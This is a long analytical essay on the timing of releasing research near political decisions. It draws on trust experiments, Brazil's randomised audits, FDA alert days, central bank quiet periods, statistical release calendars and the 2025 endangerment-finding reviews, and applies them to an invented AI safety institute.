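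| Experiment | Trust in the journal or scientist | Trust in other scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang: endorsement of Biden, Trump supporters | −0.85 (informed), −0.63 (unbiased) | −0.13 (informed), −0.16 (unbiased) |
| Zhang: endorsement of Biden, Biden supporters | +0.11 (informed), +0.05 (unbiased)* | +0.05 (informed)*, +0.02 (unbiased)* |
| Thürmer and colleagues: rallies and letters | −0.15 (competence) | Not measured |
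| Thürmer and colleagues: arrest at a blockade | −0.63 (expertise), −0.54 (credibility of findings) | −0.25 (same research field) |

*Effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that chance could easily explain. The two research teams calculated their effects differently, so the comparison is approximate.*

Ordinary activism did little harm, and it had no significant effect on whether people agreed with the scientist's message. The findings of the scientist who had been in trouble with the police still scored 6.7 out of 10 for credibility, against 8.2 for the other scientist's. The damage was greatest among people who already had little trust in science. Each participant saw both scientists, which may have made the contrast more obvious than it would be in everyday life.

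Thürmer and colleagues also review an experiment in which climate scientists wrote opinion articles. Scientists who presented information and suggested education campaigns were seen as more credible than those who gave only information, but this advantage disappeared when they recommended regulation. This gives the director a reason to publish the test results without calling for the bill to pass.

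An institute that says nothing about policy may still lose some readers' trust. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans invented academic profiles with political posts based on real tweets, then repeated the study with 2,000 more people. Participants found politically neutral scientists the most credible. They rated strongly Democratic scientists 11% lower and strongly Republican ones 39% lower. A further task used only profiles of economists, some of whom shared only research on a politically charged subject and gave no sign of which party they supported. Republicans still found these economists less credible when the research conflicted with their own politics, while Democrats found them more credible when it agreed with theirs. A test result that supports one party's bill could divide readers in the same way, even if the institute never mentions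 the bill.

### Why a finding near a vote is different from an endorsement

Readers of an endorsement know what its publisher wants, but anyone who wonders about the director's motives for the institute's report must guess from its wording, its date and who benefits. Readers learn nothing about motive from an endorsement's date, because everyone knows it has to appear before the election to be useful. A safety evaluation would be useful in any month, so people may see a meaning in the month the director chooses.

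If other testers repeat the break-in, the institute can regain trust it lost by publishing at an awkward time, whereas no later test can show that a journal was right to back a candidate. Withholding an endorsement also does less harm than withholding the institute's finding. Voters who never hear which candidate *Nature* prefers can still read the same facts about the pandemic, but legislators who never see the institute's report may not know that the model can break into a hospital network.

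For these reasons, Zhang's figures probably overstate the trust an institute would lose by publishing a plain report before an election. Before showing participants either message, Zhang also asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, those who thought it not likely at all lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. If people react to unexpected release dates in the same way, an institute would lose less trust by announcing its dates well in advance. This inference is tentative, because Zhang's participants were surprised by the endorsement itself, not its timing.

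### Brazil's audits before and after an election

The strongest evidence on how official findings affect votes comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It held the draws together with the national lottery and invited journalists and political parties to watch. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent about ten days in each town. The government posted a summary of the findings online and sent it to the media.

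In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) used the lottery as a natural experiment. They studied 373 towns whose mayors were eligible to run for a second term in October 2004. The government had released audits of 205 of these towns before the election and of the other 168 only afterwards. Because the lottery decided the order, the two groups were alike in almost every respect, including the amount of corruption. Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare equally corrupt towns where the audit was or was not public before the vote.

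They measured corruption by counting violations such as rigged contracts, missing money and inflated invoices. Leaving out the town's other characteristics, their main equation is

R = α + β₀C + β₁A + β₂(A × C),

where R is the chance that the mayor wins re-election, C is the number of violations, and A is 1 if the audit came out before the election and 0 if it came out later. The effect of early release is β₁ + β₂C, so it can help a mayor with a clean record and hurt a corrupt one.

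On average, re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower in the towns with earlier audits, but with a standard error of 5.3 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of early release varied with the number of violations auditors had found. It cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points where they had found two violations and by almost 14 where they had found three. If the effect is linear in the number of violations, as in the equation, it would be close to zero at one violation, and a mayor with none would gain about 7 points. This fits Ferraz and Finan's explanation that voters already expected some corruption and punished only mayors who turned out to be more corrupt than they had expected.

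Local radio made the effects larger. In towns with one station, early release of an audit showing two violations reduced the mayor's chances of reelection by 11 percentage points. In towns with local radio, an audit that found no corruption raised those chances by 17 points. This also supports releasing reassuring findings on time, since honest mayors whose audits came out after the election missed the benefit.

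Politicians used the audits against their opponents. In the small town of Viçosa, the challenger publicised one with pamphlets and a large television screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors. The town had been chosen by public lottery, so nobody could fairly have accused the auditors of choosing the date to hurt him.

The estimates for radio are less secure than the main comparison because the lottery did not decide which towns were corrupt or had a radio station, and only about 100 of the 373 towns had one. The study compares audits released before the election with audits released after it. The earlier audits came out over more than a year, and Ferraz and Finan did not test whether a release in the last week worked differently from one ten months earlier. Their results are closer to a measure of the effect of holding a finding back until after the vote.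 In towns with several violations, that effect was large enough to keep some corrupt mayors in office.

### Information that didn't change votes, and information that did

Other attempts to inform voters have had much weaker effects. In the Metaketa I project, independent teams planned seven randomised trials in six countries, including Brazil. They gave voters non-partisan information about politicians' performance before an election and agreed in advance how to combine the results. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019), Thad Dunning and colleagues reported no overall evidence that such campaigns changed how people voted. The teams analysed information that was better than voters expected separately from information that was worse, so the null result is not explained by opposite effects cancelling out, as they did in the Brazilian average.

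The way the information reached people may matter more. The trials mostly delivered it directly to voters, for example in leaflets, videos or meetings. In Brazil, radio presenters discussed the audits and rival candidates campaigned on them, so voters could hear the same finding many times and knew that their neighbours had heard it too. If that explains the difference, a technical report on the institute's website would change few votes in a general election unless journalists or candidates took it up. The vote on the bill is different because a few hundred legislators, many with staff to read reports for them, can learn about a finding much more easily than millions of voters. Neither study examined legislators.

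Some information affects votes even when people have little time to absorb it. During Peru's 2026 general election, logistical failures delayed voting at thirteen locations in southern Lima, so about 55,000 registered voters could vote after election-night estimates and some official results had come out. In *Information and voting*, Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026) compared these locations with others that voted on time and had similar populations and past voting patterns. The late voters' choices differed in ways that suggest they were responding to which presidential candidates could still win. Each party's share of the legislative vote shifted in the same direction as its share of the presidential vote, but by less.

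The delay was not randomly assigned, and it may have affected who came back to vote. Early results are also unusually easy to use, because anyone can see how a candidate having no hope of winning bears on a vote. Most people would need help to understand what a simulated break-in means for a bill.

### Fridays and crowded news days

Publishers can also reduce a finding's impact by releasing it when few people are paying attention. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet (2009) compared how share prices responded to company results announced on different weekdays. The immediate response to Friday announcements was 15% smaller than on other weekdays, and the delayed response was 70% larger. Investors caught up later, which limits the harm in a market that trades every week, but voters and legislators who learn of a finding after a vote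 can no longer use it in that decision.

People can die when safety warnings get too little attention. In *The Friday Effect*, Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020) studied US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alerts warning doctors and patients about newly discovered side effects of drugs. The study covered 441 alerts issued from 1999 to 2016, according to Awesome Capital's *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly* (2022). People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media, and news outlets mentioned them in 23% to 66% fewer articles. Diestre and colleagues estimate that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce serious complications from the drug by 6% to 15% and deaths by 22% to 36%. Diestre said the FDA would do better to hold a Friday alert until the following week.

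Friday was nevertheless the FDA's most common day for alerts. Companies that had lobbied the agency were 49% to 56% more likely to have theirs come out on a Friday. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that companies influenced a release date in their own interest and against the public's, since they benefit when a warning gets less attention. It isn't proof, because nobody assigned the weekdays at random, and companies that lobby may differ from others in the drugs they sell or in how long they negotiate over the wording of a warning. The estimates of harm also rely on side effects reported to the FDA, and publicity can change how many people report them.

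Governments appear to use busy news days as well. Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, compared the dates of Israeli and Palestinian attacks with the content of US evening news. Israeli attacks were more likely on the day before important, predictable events that would dominate US television. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. Attacks can be timed only around events that people foresee, so focusing on predictable events helps to separate deliberate timing from coincidence.

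Kattan (2023), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, applied the same reasoning to 200 cases of misconduct by US politicians between 1970 and 2019. She measured how crowded the news was by how much airtime the three main television networks gave their top three stories. She separated weeks made busy by predictable events, such as sports finals and famous trials, from those made busy by unpredictable ones, such as disasters and the deaths of famous people. Scandals were more likely to appear when predictable events filled the news, which Kattan takes as a sign that politicians released their own bad news when it would attract little attention. For unpredictable events, the effect was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

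This result is weaker than it first appears. Kattan's estimate is 0.376 for predictable events (standard error 0.116) and 0.129 for unpredictable ones (standard error 0.197). If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. A simple comparison of scandals with crowded news, which used neither type of event, found no relationship.

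Hiding bad news doesn't always require foresight either. Kattan quotes a British government adviser, Jo Moore, who on the afternoon of 11 September 2001 called it “a very good day” to release any news the government wanted to bury. Nobody in her office could have predicted the attacks, but a publisher can hold a finished document until some other event draws attention away. This is easier when outsiders don't know when the document was finished. If the maker in the invented case has an embarrassing unpublished test result, it can release the result on the night of the general election and later say truthfully that it was public.

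### The experiment nobody has run

Brazil's audits show that official findings released before a vote can inform voters, and the studies of endorsements and activism show that scientists can lose trust by taking sides. None of these studies measured how the credibility of an AI safety evaluation changes when it is released closer to a decision. The vaccine experiment is the most similar study, but no published experiment appears to have varied only how close to an election a finding was released, either for findings about AI or for scientific findings that don't involve accepting a medical treatment.

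Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Everyone would read a short report from the same institute, identical except for its release date and result. The release date would be three months before an election, one week before or one week after, and half of each group would read an alarming result and half a reassuring one. Researchers would then ask how much people believed the result and whether they would trust the institute's next report. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in trust in scientists that Zhang found among Trump supporters, each of the six versions would need roughly 700 readers. The total of about 4,200 is almost exactly the size of Zhang's sample, but comparing supporters of different parties would require more people.

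Even a well-run survey would not capture how opponents use a release date. Participants would read the date in a line of text, but many voters in a real campaign would first hear about it from a politician who wanted them to ignore the report.

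## Central banks and statistical offices: set calendars and periods of silence

Central banks' interest-rate decisions offer a rough substitute for that missing experiment. Rate-setting committees meet on dates fixed months in advance, their members speak in public between meetings, and traders respond to a remark within minutes. Researchers can therefore compare remarks made shortly before a decision with remarks made at other times. Many central banks decided years ago that remarks just before a decision do more harm than good, and adopted quiet periods.

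In a 2021 survey by the trade publication Central Banking, 16 of 32 central banks had a quiet period. These periods lasted 10 days on average and ranged from 2 to 21 days.

### How a quiet period works

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Under the Fed's *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants*, a period of silence begins on the second Saturday before each scheduled meeting and lasts until the end of the day after the meeting. During this period, the members of the Fed's board and the presidents of all its regional banks, even those without a vote that year, may not share their views on the economy or monetary policy with the public, in speeches or in private conversations. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists eight of these periods in 2026, each 13 days long, so they cover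 more than a quarter of the year.

Fed staff follow separate rules, which the Federal Reserve (2011) reaffirmed in January 2026. During the silence they may still publish regular data series, surveys and model results, and answer technical questions about a release. They need written approval from the Fed's chair or the president of their regional bank to publish anything that involves their own judgement, so new interpretations mostly have to wait.

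The European Central Bank (ECB) has a shorter period of seven days before a meeting, when members of its Governing Council avoid comments that could influence expectations about monetary policy, according to the ECB's *What is the quiet period?* (2016). The ECB called this "purdah" until 2014, when it dropped the word because of its outdated associations with gender. The Bank of England has one rule for its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, and another, in its *FPC external communications code*, for its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for dangers to the financial system.

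| Committee | When members are silent | Subjects covered | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, interest rates | Second Saturday before the meeting to the end of the day after | The economy and monetary policy | Regular data; staff contacts with other parts of government |
| ECB, interest rates | Seven days before the meeting | Anything that could influence expectations about monetary policy | Remarks on unrelated subjects |
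| Bank of England, interest rates | Start of deliberations, usually 8 or 9 days before the announcement, until publication | Anything likely to appear in the minutes or the Monetary Policy Report | Regular meetings with other authorities |
| Bank of England, financial stability | Start of the policy meeting until the record is published | Anything likely to appear in the record or the Financial Stability Report | Regular meetings with other authorities |

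Central banks give two main reasons for these rules: a hint can set off speculation and sudden price movements, and it can disrupt the committee's own work. Don Kohn, a member of the Fed's committee from 2002 to 2010, told Marketplace (2024) that members spend the days before a meeting building a consensus, including on how to word the decision, and that even an accidental hint could disturb this process.

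The Fed also has rules to stop staff from profiting from inside knowledge. Employees who have seen the most confidential papers may not trade securities during the period of silence, and staff with access to any confidential Federal Open Market Committee information may not bet on the committee's decisions, on prediction markets or elsewhere.

Quiet periods restrict individual officials more than the institution. On Sunday 15 March 2020, during a quiet period, the Fed cut interest rates almost to zero in response to the pandemic rather than wait for the meeting it had scheduled for that week. The Bank of England also allows a collective statement outside its normal schedule, but only the governor may deliver it.

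The Fed's meeting schedule for 2027 raises the question of what a quiet period protects when there is no decision. In June 2026 the new chair, Kevin Warsh, set up a task force to review the Fed's communications (Fortune, 2026). On 12 November the Federal Reserve (2026) announced a revised schedule for 2027, which includes a strategy meeting without a vote on interest rates. *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule* (Cloud Y, 2026) reports that the Fed's calendar of quiet periods then disappeared. The existing policy, read literally, covers every regularly scheduled meeting, with or without a vote. But the usual reasons for silence are much weaker if members have no decision to reveal.

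### What happens when officials speak anyway

*Purdah* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2009) tested the argument about markets by comparing how financial markets responded to Fed communication during the quiet period and outside it. Short-term interest rates reacted three to four times more strongly to statements made during the quiet period. Those statements also made prices more volatile, whereas statements at other times tended to calm markets.

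This supports the banks' belief that timing matters, but it doesn't show that the nearness of the meeting causes the whole difference. Officials who break the silence may have more surprising things to say. Each remark may also be more noticeable because there are so few others.

Rieder and Gnan (2021), in *The (Not So) Quiet Period*, call quiet periods "double-edged swords" for that second reason. They obtained confidential summaries in which ECB staff record what Governing Council members say during the quiet period and mark which remarks break the rules. They used these labels rather than judging for themselves what counted as a breach. Council members made 991 recorded statements during the 131 quiet periods between October 2008 and December 2021. The ECB classed 134 of the statements as breaches, an average of about one per meeting.

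To measure the effect of a breach, Rieder and Gnan looked at interest rates in financial contracts that depend on the ECB's expected decisions. They compared the median rate in the ten minutes starting an hour before the news report with the median in the ten minutes ending half an hour after it. They then measured the same change around 5,000 random moments in quiet periods, on days without a breach. Rates for the next one to three months moved more than twice as much around breaches by senior figures (the ECB's executive board and the governors from the five largest euro economies) as around the random moments. Breaches by governors from smaller countries had no clear effect.

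Breaches by senior figures moved rates 50% to 80% as much as the ECB's announcement of a decision. Rates covering the next few meetings responded most, which suggests that traders learned more about when a change would come than about whether it would.

Rieder and Gnan found signs that some breaches were accidental and others motivated. Breaches were more common at the start of the quiet period, when members may have forgotten it had begun or a newspaper may have printed an earlier interview late. They were also more common when inflation in a member's own country was far from the ECB's target. A typical increase in that gap (one standard deviation) raised the probability of a breach by two to three percentage points, compared with an overall rate of about 13.5% of statements. Members who had temporarily lost their vote under the council's rotation system did not break the rules more often,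 so there is no sign that they were using the press to make up for it. The ECB has no formal penalty for a breach, although colleagues may complain.

The number of breaches did not predict whether the ECB would change its policy, but members more often declined to comment before meetings at which they changed policy or disagreed. Journalists may ask more questions when they expect a change, so the refusals need not have revealed anything new.

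Officials can also avoid the rules by speaking anonymously. Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023), in *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks*, studied 368 leaks about ECB policy from 2002 to 2021. In the 35 minutes around a leak, interest rates moved 60% to 95% more than normal and 15% to 30% more than around public statements by named council members. Named statements tended to bring market expectations closer to the eventual decision, but leaks usually did not. Ehrmann and colleagues conclude that many leaks come from people in the minority, and that traders would usually do better to ignore leaks.

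Outsiders also keep talking when a central bank goes quiet. *Information Acquisition ahead of Monetary Policy Announcements* uses Twitter discussion of the ECB during its quiet periods to study how people exchange information when the bank supplies none. Much of that discussion was among experts on monetary policy. If an AI institute went silent about a model before a vote, the public would hear about it from the model's maker and campaigners instead.

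### Silence before an election

A central bank limits what its officials say before a rate meeting to protect a decision it will announce within days. Before an election, it does so to avoid appearing to take sides in a decision that belongs to voters. Because the purposes differ, the exemptions are almost reversed. Officials may speak about nearly anything except monetary policy before a rate decision, whereas during an election campaign the Bank of England cancels most speeches but still announces and explains its rate decisions.

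Before the June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, Mark Carney, then the governor, had the Bank of England follow the spirit of the government's rules for public bodies, although they did not strictly apply to it. Under the guidance he sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Carney 2016), officials were to refuse interviews for the four weeks before the vote, give no public speeches about the British economy and avoid events with campaigning politicians. Rate announcements, minutes and other scheduled policy publications would go ahead. The Bank would consider holding back working papers and other non-urgent documents, especially politically sensitive ones.

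The guidance differed from the civil service's rules on whether to support ministers who were campaigning to remain in the EU. Civil servants were expected to do so until the restricted period began, because remaining was government policy. The Bank would not, because it answered to Parliament and not to individual ministers.

The Bank of England followed a similar approach in later general elections. In 2017 organisers cancelled a talk by its chief economist, Andy Haldane, but the Bank kept its plans for the May Inflation Report and press conference (Bloomberg, 2017). In 2024 the governor, Andrew Bailey, and other senior officials cancelled speeches. MNI's *BOE Cancels Appearances Until After Election* reported that minutes, necessary supervisory statements and routine data would appear as planned.

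Silence before the 2019 election could have made a rate cut more of a surprise. In November, two members of the rate-setting committee unexpectedly voted for an immediate cut, and the committee as a whole indicated that it might cut rates if the economy weakened. With the election due on 12 December and the next decision a week later, officials could do little to prepare markets for a cut, BNN Bloomberg noted. The committee left rates unchanged in December, so the missing speeches probably did little harm.

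Financial stability reports have been harder to schedule around elections. Each year the Bank of England tested whether the largest banks could survive a severe hypothetical recession. In 2019 it moved the results, together with its Financial Stability Report, to 16 December, four days after the election. All seven banks passed, so voters did not get this reassuring news before they voted. In 2024 the Bank published its mid-year stability report on 27 June, a week before the election.

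These choices are consistent with the guidance, which lets the Bank postpone anything that is not urgent. But the guidance leaves officials to decide what is urgent after they have begun to see the results. In 2019 the short delay did little harm and the results were good. If a large bank had failed the test, the Bank would have had to explain why it was keeping the news from voters and depositors. If the Bank had fixed a rule before the test began, it would not have had to decide whether to delay the results.

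### Carney's warnings and Dudley's proposal

In 2016 the Bank warned about the risks of the referendum as well as publishing routine documents. In March its Financial Policy Committee called the referendum the most significant near-term domestic risk to financial stability. In May, before the restricted period began, Carney said that a vote to leave could slow the economy and might cause a technical recession (two consecutive quarters of shrinking output). In its June minutes, published on schedule a week before the vote, the Bank described the referendum as the largest immediate risk facing British financial markets.

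Carney had set out his defence to a House of Lords committee in April, arguing that reporting a major risk did not mean joining in politics. He said that suppressing a judgement would be political if it fell within the Bank's responsibilities and influenced its actions. The Bank had already acted on its judgement by arranging extra auctions at which banks could borrow cash around the time of the vote, and it would have struggled to explain them without mentioning the referendum.

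The Conservative MP Bernard Jenkin, who supported leaving the EU, told Carney in a letter that the law on the restricted period required him to stay silent. Carney replied that Jenkin misunderstood central bank independence. Two former Conservative chancellors and two former party leaders accused the Bank and the Treasury of spreading phoney forecasts to frighten voters. Other critics worried that a governor who predicts a fall in the currency may help cause it.

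Both sides could cite later events. The pound fell sharply the morning after the vote, as the Bank had warned, but no recession followed. Carney had said only that a recession was possible, and the Bank cut interest rates that August, which may have helped prevent one. His defence is strongest for the stability warnings, because they explained measures the Bank was taking. It is weaker for the recession remark, a less certain forecast that campaigners could easily repeat without its qualifications.

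In August 2019, William Dudley, who had been president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until 2018, argued in a Bloomberg column that the Fed should not cushion the economy from President Trump's trade war with China. He added that Fed officials should consider how their decisions would affect the 2020 election, because Trump's re-election arguably threatened the economy and the Fed's independence. A Fed spokesperson replied that political considerations played no role in its decisions, which depended only on the goals Congress had set for prices and employment. Dudley soon wrote that he had not meant that the Fed should take sides.

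Carney wanted to tell voters what the Bank expected to happen. Dudley's original column suggested choosing a policy partly for its effect on the vote, which is much closer to strategic timing. Dudley had left the Fed, but anyone who disliked its later decisions could still cite his column as evidence of a motive. An AI researcher who publicly proposes releasing results when they will do a candidate the most damage creates the same problem for colleagues who have no such plan.

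The Fed asks its officials to avoid any appearance of partisanship, but its communications policy contains no special period of silence before elections. The Fed cut interest rates by half a percentage point on 18 September 2024, less than seven weeks before a presidential election. Waiting until after the vote would have been easier to present as neutral, but borrowers would have paid higher rates for longer, and Trump's opponents could have said the Fed was helping him.

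### Release calendars

Statistical offices have less choice than central banks about when to release information. In 1985 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which governs the most important US economic indicators, such as the unemployment rate. Agencies must publish the release dates for these figures before each calendar year begins. They may change a date only in special and unforeseen circumstances, and must announce and explain the change. The directive also sets a goal of publishing figures within 22 working days after the period they cover ends, which limits how long an agency can withhold an unwelcome figure.

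British official statistics follow the Code of Practice for Statistics, whose 2018 edition calls for a calendar of releases for the next twelve months, with each exact date announced at least four weeks ahead where practicable. A department's chief statistician has sole authority over the timing, so a minister cannot order a delay to bad news. Ministers must issue their statements about the figures separately, which helps readers tell the evidence from the government's account of it.

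Both systems keep publishing during campaigns. On 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 12,000 jobs in October. Hurricanes and a strike had held the number down, but it was poor news for the governing party. On 19 June 2024, two weeks before the British general election, the Office for National Statistics reported that inflation had returned to the official 2% target, which the governing party welcomed. Because both release dates had been set in advance, neither agency had to decide whether its result was suitable to publish during a campaign.

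Publishing a figure on a set date doesn't make it less misleading. Three days before Britain's general election of June 1970, official statistics showed a trade deficit of £31 million for the previous month, much of it due to the purchase of two jumbo jets. The Labour government had been campaigning on its economic record, and it lost. A single month's trade figures are a poor guide to the state of an economy, but voters had only three days to learn this.

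### Early access for ministers

Governments often see the numbers before the public does. Under the US directive, the president receives the main indicators in advance through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The original text barred other executive branch officials from commenting until an hour after publication, so that the public would hear the agency's account first. On 1 June 2018, over an hour before the monthly jobs report, Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. He gave no figures, but traders correctly guessed that they were good.

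Britain allowed ministers and officials to see many statistics up to 24 hours early. Critics objected that this gave the government time to prepare its interpretation. Economists also found that, shortly before a release, the pound often moved in the direction the figures would justify, which suggested that somebody was leaking them. The Office for National Statistics ended ministers' routine early access in July 2017, though a few users with a practical need kept some access. The Bank of England's communications code still allows members of its rate-setting committee to see certain figures early, with the National Statistician's approval, and forbids them to give any clue about the contents.

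Even strict rules do not prevent accusations. In August 2024, on a date announced in advance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a preliminary estimate that the economy had 818,000 fewer jobs than the bureau had previously reported. The news hurt the Democrats, who were in power. A year later, President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report, and alleged without evidence that the bureau had manipulated figures before the election to help the Democrats. The bureau's defenders could use the calendar to show that it had not chosen the date of the 2024 release, but Trump still had the power to remove McEntarfer.

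### How much of this AI institutes could borrow

The case for a quiet period depends on the institution having a decision of its own to protect. The institute in the invented case has none, because legislators will vote on the bill and the maker will decide when to launch. If the law let the institute approve models before launch, its officials would have good reason to say nothing while they deliberated. Without that power, its silence would keep information from the legislators and the maker as they decide.

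Silence around product launches would also be hard to limit. The Fed has only eight meetings a year, and the Bank of England doesn't usually go quiet for local elections, since it is accountable to the national Parliament. An AI institute would face launches by many companies. If developers released 20 important models a year on unrelated dates, and the institute kept silent for 13 days around each, it would be silent for about half the year, allowing for overlaps.

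The Bank also has more legal independence than the institute. Carney could refuse to support ministers because Parliament had given the Bank its responsibilities. The institute's director depends on money from a department whose minister is standing for re-election, and she may have no legal basis for refusing if the minister asks her to delay a release. Giving her sole authority over release dates, as the British code does for chief statisticians, would be a modest change, but she would also need some protection from dismissal.

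The calendar is more useful, provided its dates are close together. Suppose findings become ready at random times, so that the wait for the institute's next fixed release date is equally likely to be any length up to the full interval between dates. The table gives the probability that a finding comes out before each of the three decisions in the invented case.

| Time between release dates | Average wait | Before the vote (10 days) | Before the launch (14 days) | Before the election (21 days) |
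|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 46 days | 11% | 15% | 23% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 33% | 47% | 70% |
| 14 days | 7 days | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A quarterly calendar would usually keep the report from both legislators and voters. If the institute instead chose a fixed day each week, such as Thursday, and published everything that had become ready since the last release, the average delay would be only half a week. Some reports would still appear just before a vote, and the outside reviewers would still need to log when each one was ready. For a flaw that attackers could use immediately, the institute could publish a short notice on the weekly date saying that a finding exists, then release the details after the flaw is repaired.

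The Fed's staff rules suggest how to divide up a report. The institute could publish routine test scores on the next fixed date without anyone's approval and hold interpretations to a stricter standard. Scores and interpretations can be hard to separate, because testers use judgement in deciding what counts as a successful break-in and how much the model helped. They could reduce this problem by writing down the scoring rules before the test and publishing the results in the same format each time, whether the model did well or badly. If an interpretation needed approval, someone other than the minister should give it, because the minister has an interest in the bill and the election.

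Early access also needs different rules, because a statistical office can refuse to show anyone its figures before release, while coordinated disclosure requires the institute to show a dangerous flaw to the model's maker first. The minister doesn't need early access unless the government must act to protect hospitals. The institute could keep a public record of who saw the report and when. It could also adopt the Fed's ban on trading and betting for its own staff, since a bad result shortly before a launch might well move the maker's share price.

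## Science advice timed to a decision, or delayed past it

A statistical office can set its release dates a year ahead because it publishes the same figures every month. Scientific advisers more often answer a single question that a government is about to decide, so their work must fit the government's timetable to be useful.

Research on policymaking gives some support to the belief that late evidence goes unused. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies, mostly about health policy, of what helps or hinders governments in using evidence. Timing or opportunity appeared as a barrier in 42 of them and as a help in 24. Only poor access to research (63 studies) and unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings (54) came up more often as barriers.

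These counts show how often people mention timing, not how much it matters. Most of the studies asked people for their impressions, and few observed a decision being made. The category also includes policymakers who had no time to read research, and an earlier release would not help them much. Oliver and colleagues also found that policymakers valued researchers more when they were clearly non-partisan. This can conflict with being timely if the most useful release date is also the most political one. *How Can We Support the Use of Systematic Reviews in Policymaking?* reports that earlier reviews found governments were more likely to use research that arrived on time, but also research that agreed with what they already wanted.

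Rose, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Policy windows for the environment*, apply Kingdon's idea of policy windows to conservation science. They advise scientists to foresee windows, respond quickly, relate findings to the government's current concerns, and persevere when no window is open. In one of their examples, a British royal commission recommended removing lead from petrol. The commission avoided the dispute over how much lead harmed people's health and argued that industry and drivers could bear the cost. The government cited the report in the House of Commons less than an hour after publication and acted on it within months. In another example, a 2010 review of England's wildlife sites appeared just as a new government was looking for ways to keep its promise to be the "greenest ever".

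Rose and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate success, so the cases don't show how many well-timed reports achieved nothing. Ministers were also glad to hear what the wildlife review found. Advisers have a harder task when their evidence contradicts a plan the government has already announced.

### Two reports on climate danger

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and other sources under the Clean Air Act. On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding. On the same day, according to Reuters, as quoted in Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*, the Department of Energy released a report that played down the dangers of warming. The EPA cited the report to support its proposal.

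Before a US agency makes a rule final, it normally has to invite public comments and answer the significant ones. The EPA set a deadline of 22 September for comments. On 7 August, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, announced a review of the evidence gathered since 2009. Lowry (2025) wrote in *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence* that the review would be released in September, “in time to inform EPA’s decision process”. The Academies published it on 17 September, five days before the deadline. The committee concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it was now stronger.

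The news reports *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* (Harvey and Waldman, 2025) and *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025) describe how the groups worked.

| | National Academies | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16, including a former oil and gas consultant and a former Chevron fellow | Five, all sceptical of leading climate assessments |
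| Chosen by | The Academies | Energy Secretary Chris Wright |
| Public comments | Invited before drafting; more than 200 people and organisations responded | Invited after the draft came out |
| Reviewers | More than a dozen, including a senior official from the first Trump administration | Names withheld at publication |
| Release date | Five days before comments closed | The day of the proposal |

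Six weeks is very fast for the Academies, whose studies often take a year or more. The committee could work quickly because it was assessing published research rather than producing new results. RealClimate's *Lil’ NAS Express* (2025), a post on a blog run by climate scientists, called the report impressive given the short turnaround, though its writers were likely to agree with the conclusions anyway. The mix of authors and reviewers is better evidence of quality, because some of them had reason to object to any overstatement.

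The American Meteorological Society said that the Energy Department's report cherry-picked data, and more than 85 scientists contributed to a line-by-line critique of it. Judith Curry, who co-wrote the report, replied that policymakers need to see disagreements that consensus reports hide. That is a reasonable argument for including dissenters in a review, but it is a weak argument for letting a minister choose five people who mostly agree with one another.

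### Charges of partisanship

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, began investigating the Academies before their report came out. He called the decision to carry out the study “a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump Administration”, and objected to the use of private donations and to possible bias among the study committee's members. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked who had requested the study, since the EPA had not (CEI, 2025). The Academies usually wait for a request from an agency or Congress (Inside Climate News, *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science*).

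The Academies had paid for the work from two of their endowments, which they said kept it independent. Their speakers also noted that the Clean Air Act tells the EPA to consider the Academies' advice. If the Academies had waited for the government to request and fund a study, the EPA could have avoided receiving their advice by not asking for it. The Academies also had a financial reason to stay quiet. Their leaders had warned staff that federal cuts might eliminate about 250 of 1,100 jobs.

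The Academies timed their report strategically, choosing September to influence a decision. But they said so openly, the EPA had set the deadline, and before the committee had drafted anything, the Academies promised to publish its report. That promise is less reassuring than it would be for a new safety test, whose result nobody can foresee, because few people expected the committee to reject a conclusion supported by decades of research. Critics could fairly say that the Academies knew roughly which side their report would help.

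The Energy Department also chose its release date for a purpose. Publishing the report with the proposal gave the government a scientific argument for the repeal before outsiders could examine that argument or even know that the group existed. Critics then had almost eight weeks to respond, so the earlier secrecy harmed public scrutiny more than the release date did.

### What the courts and the EPA decided

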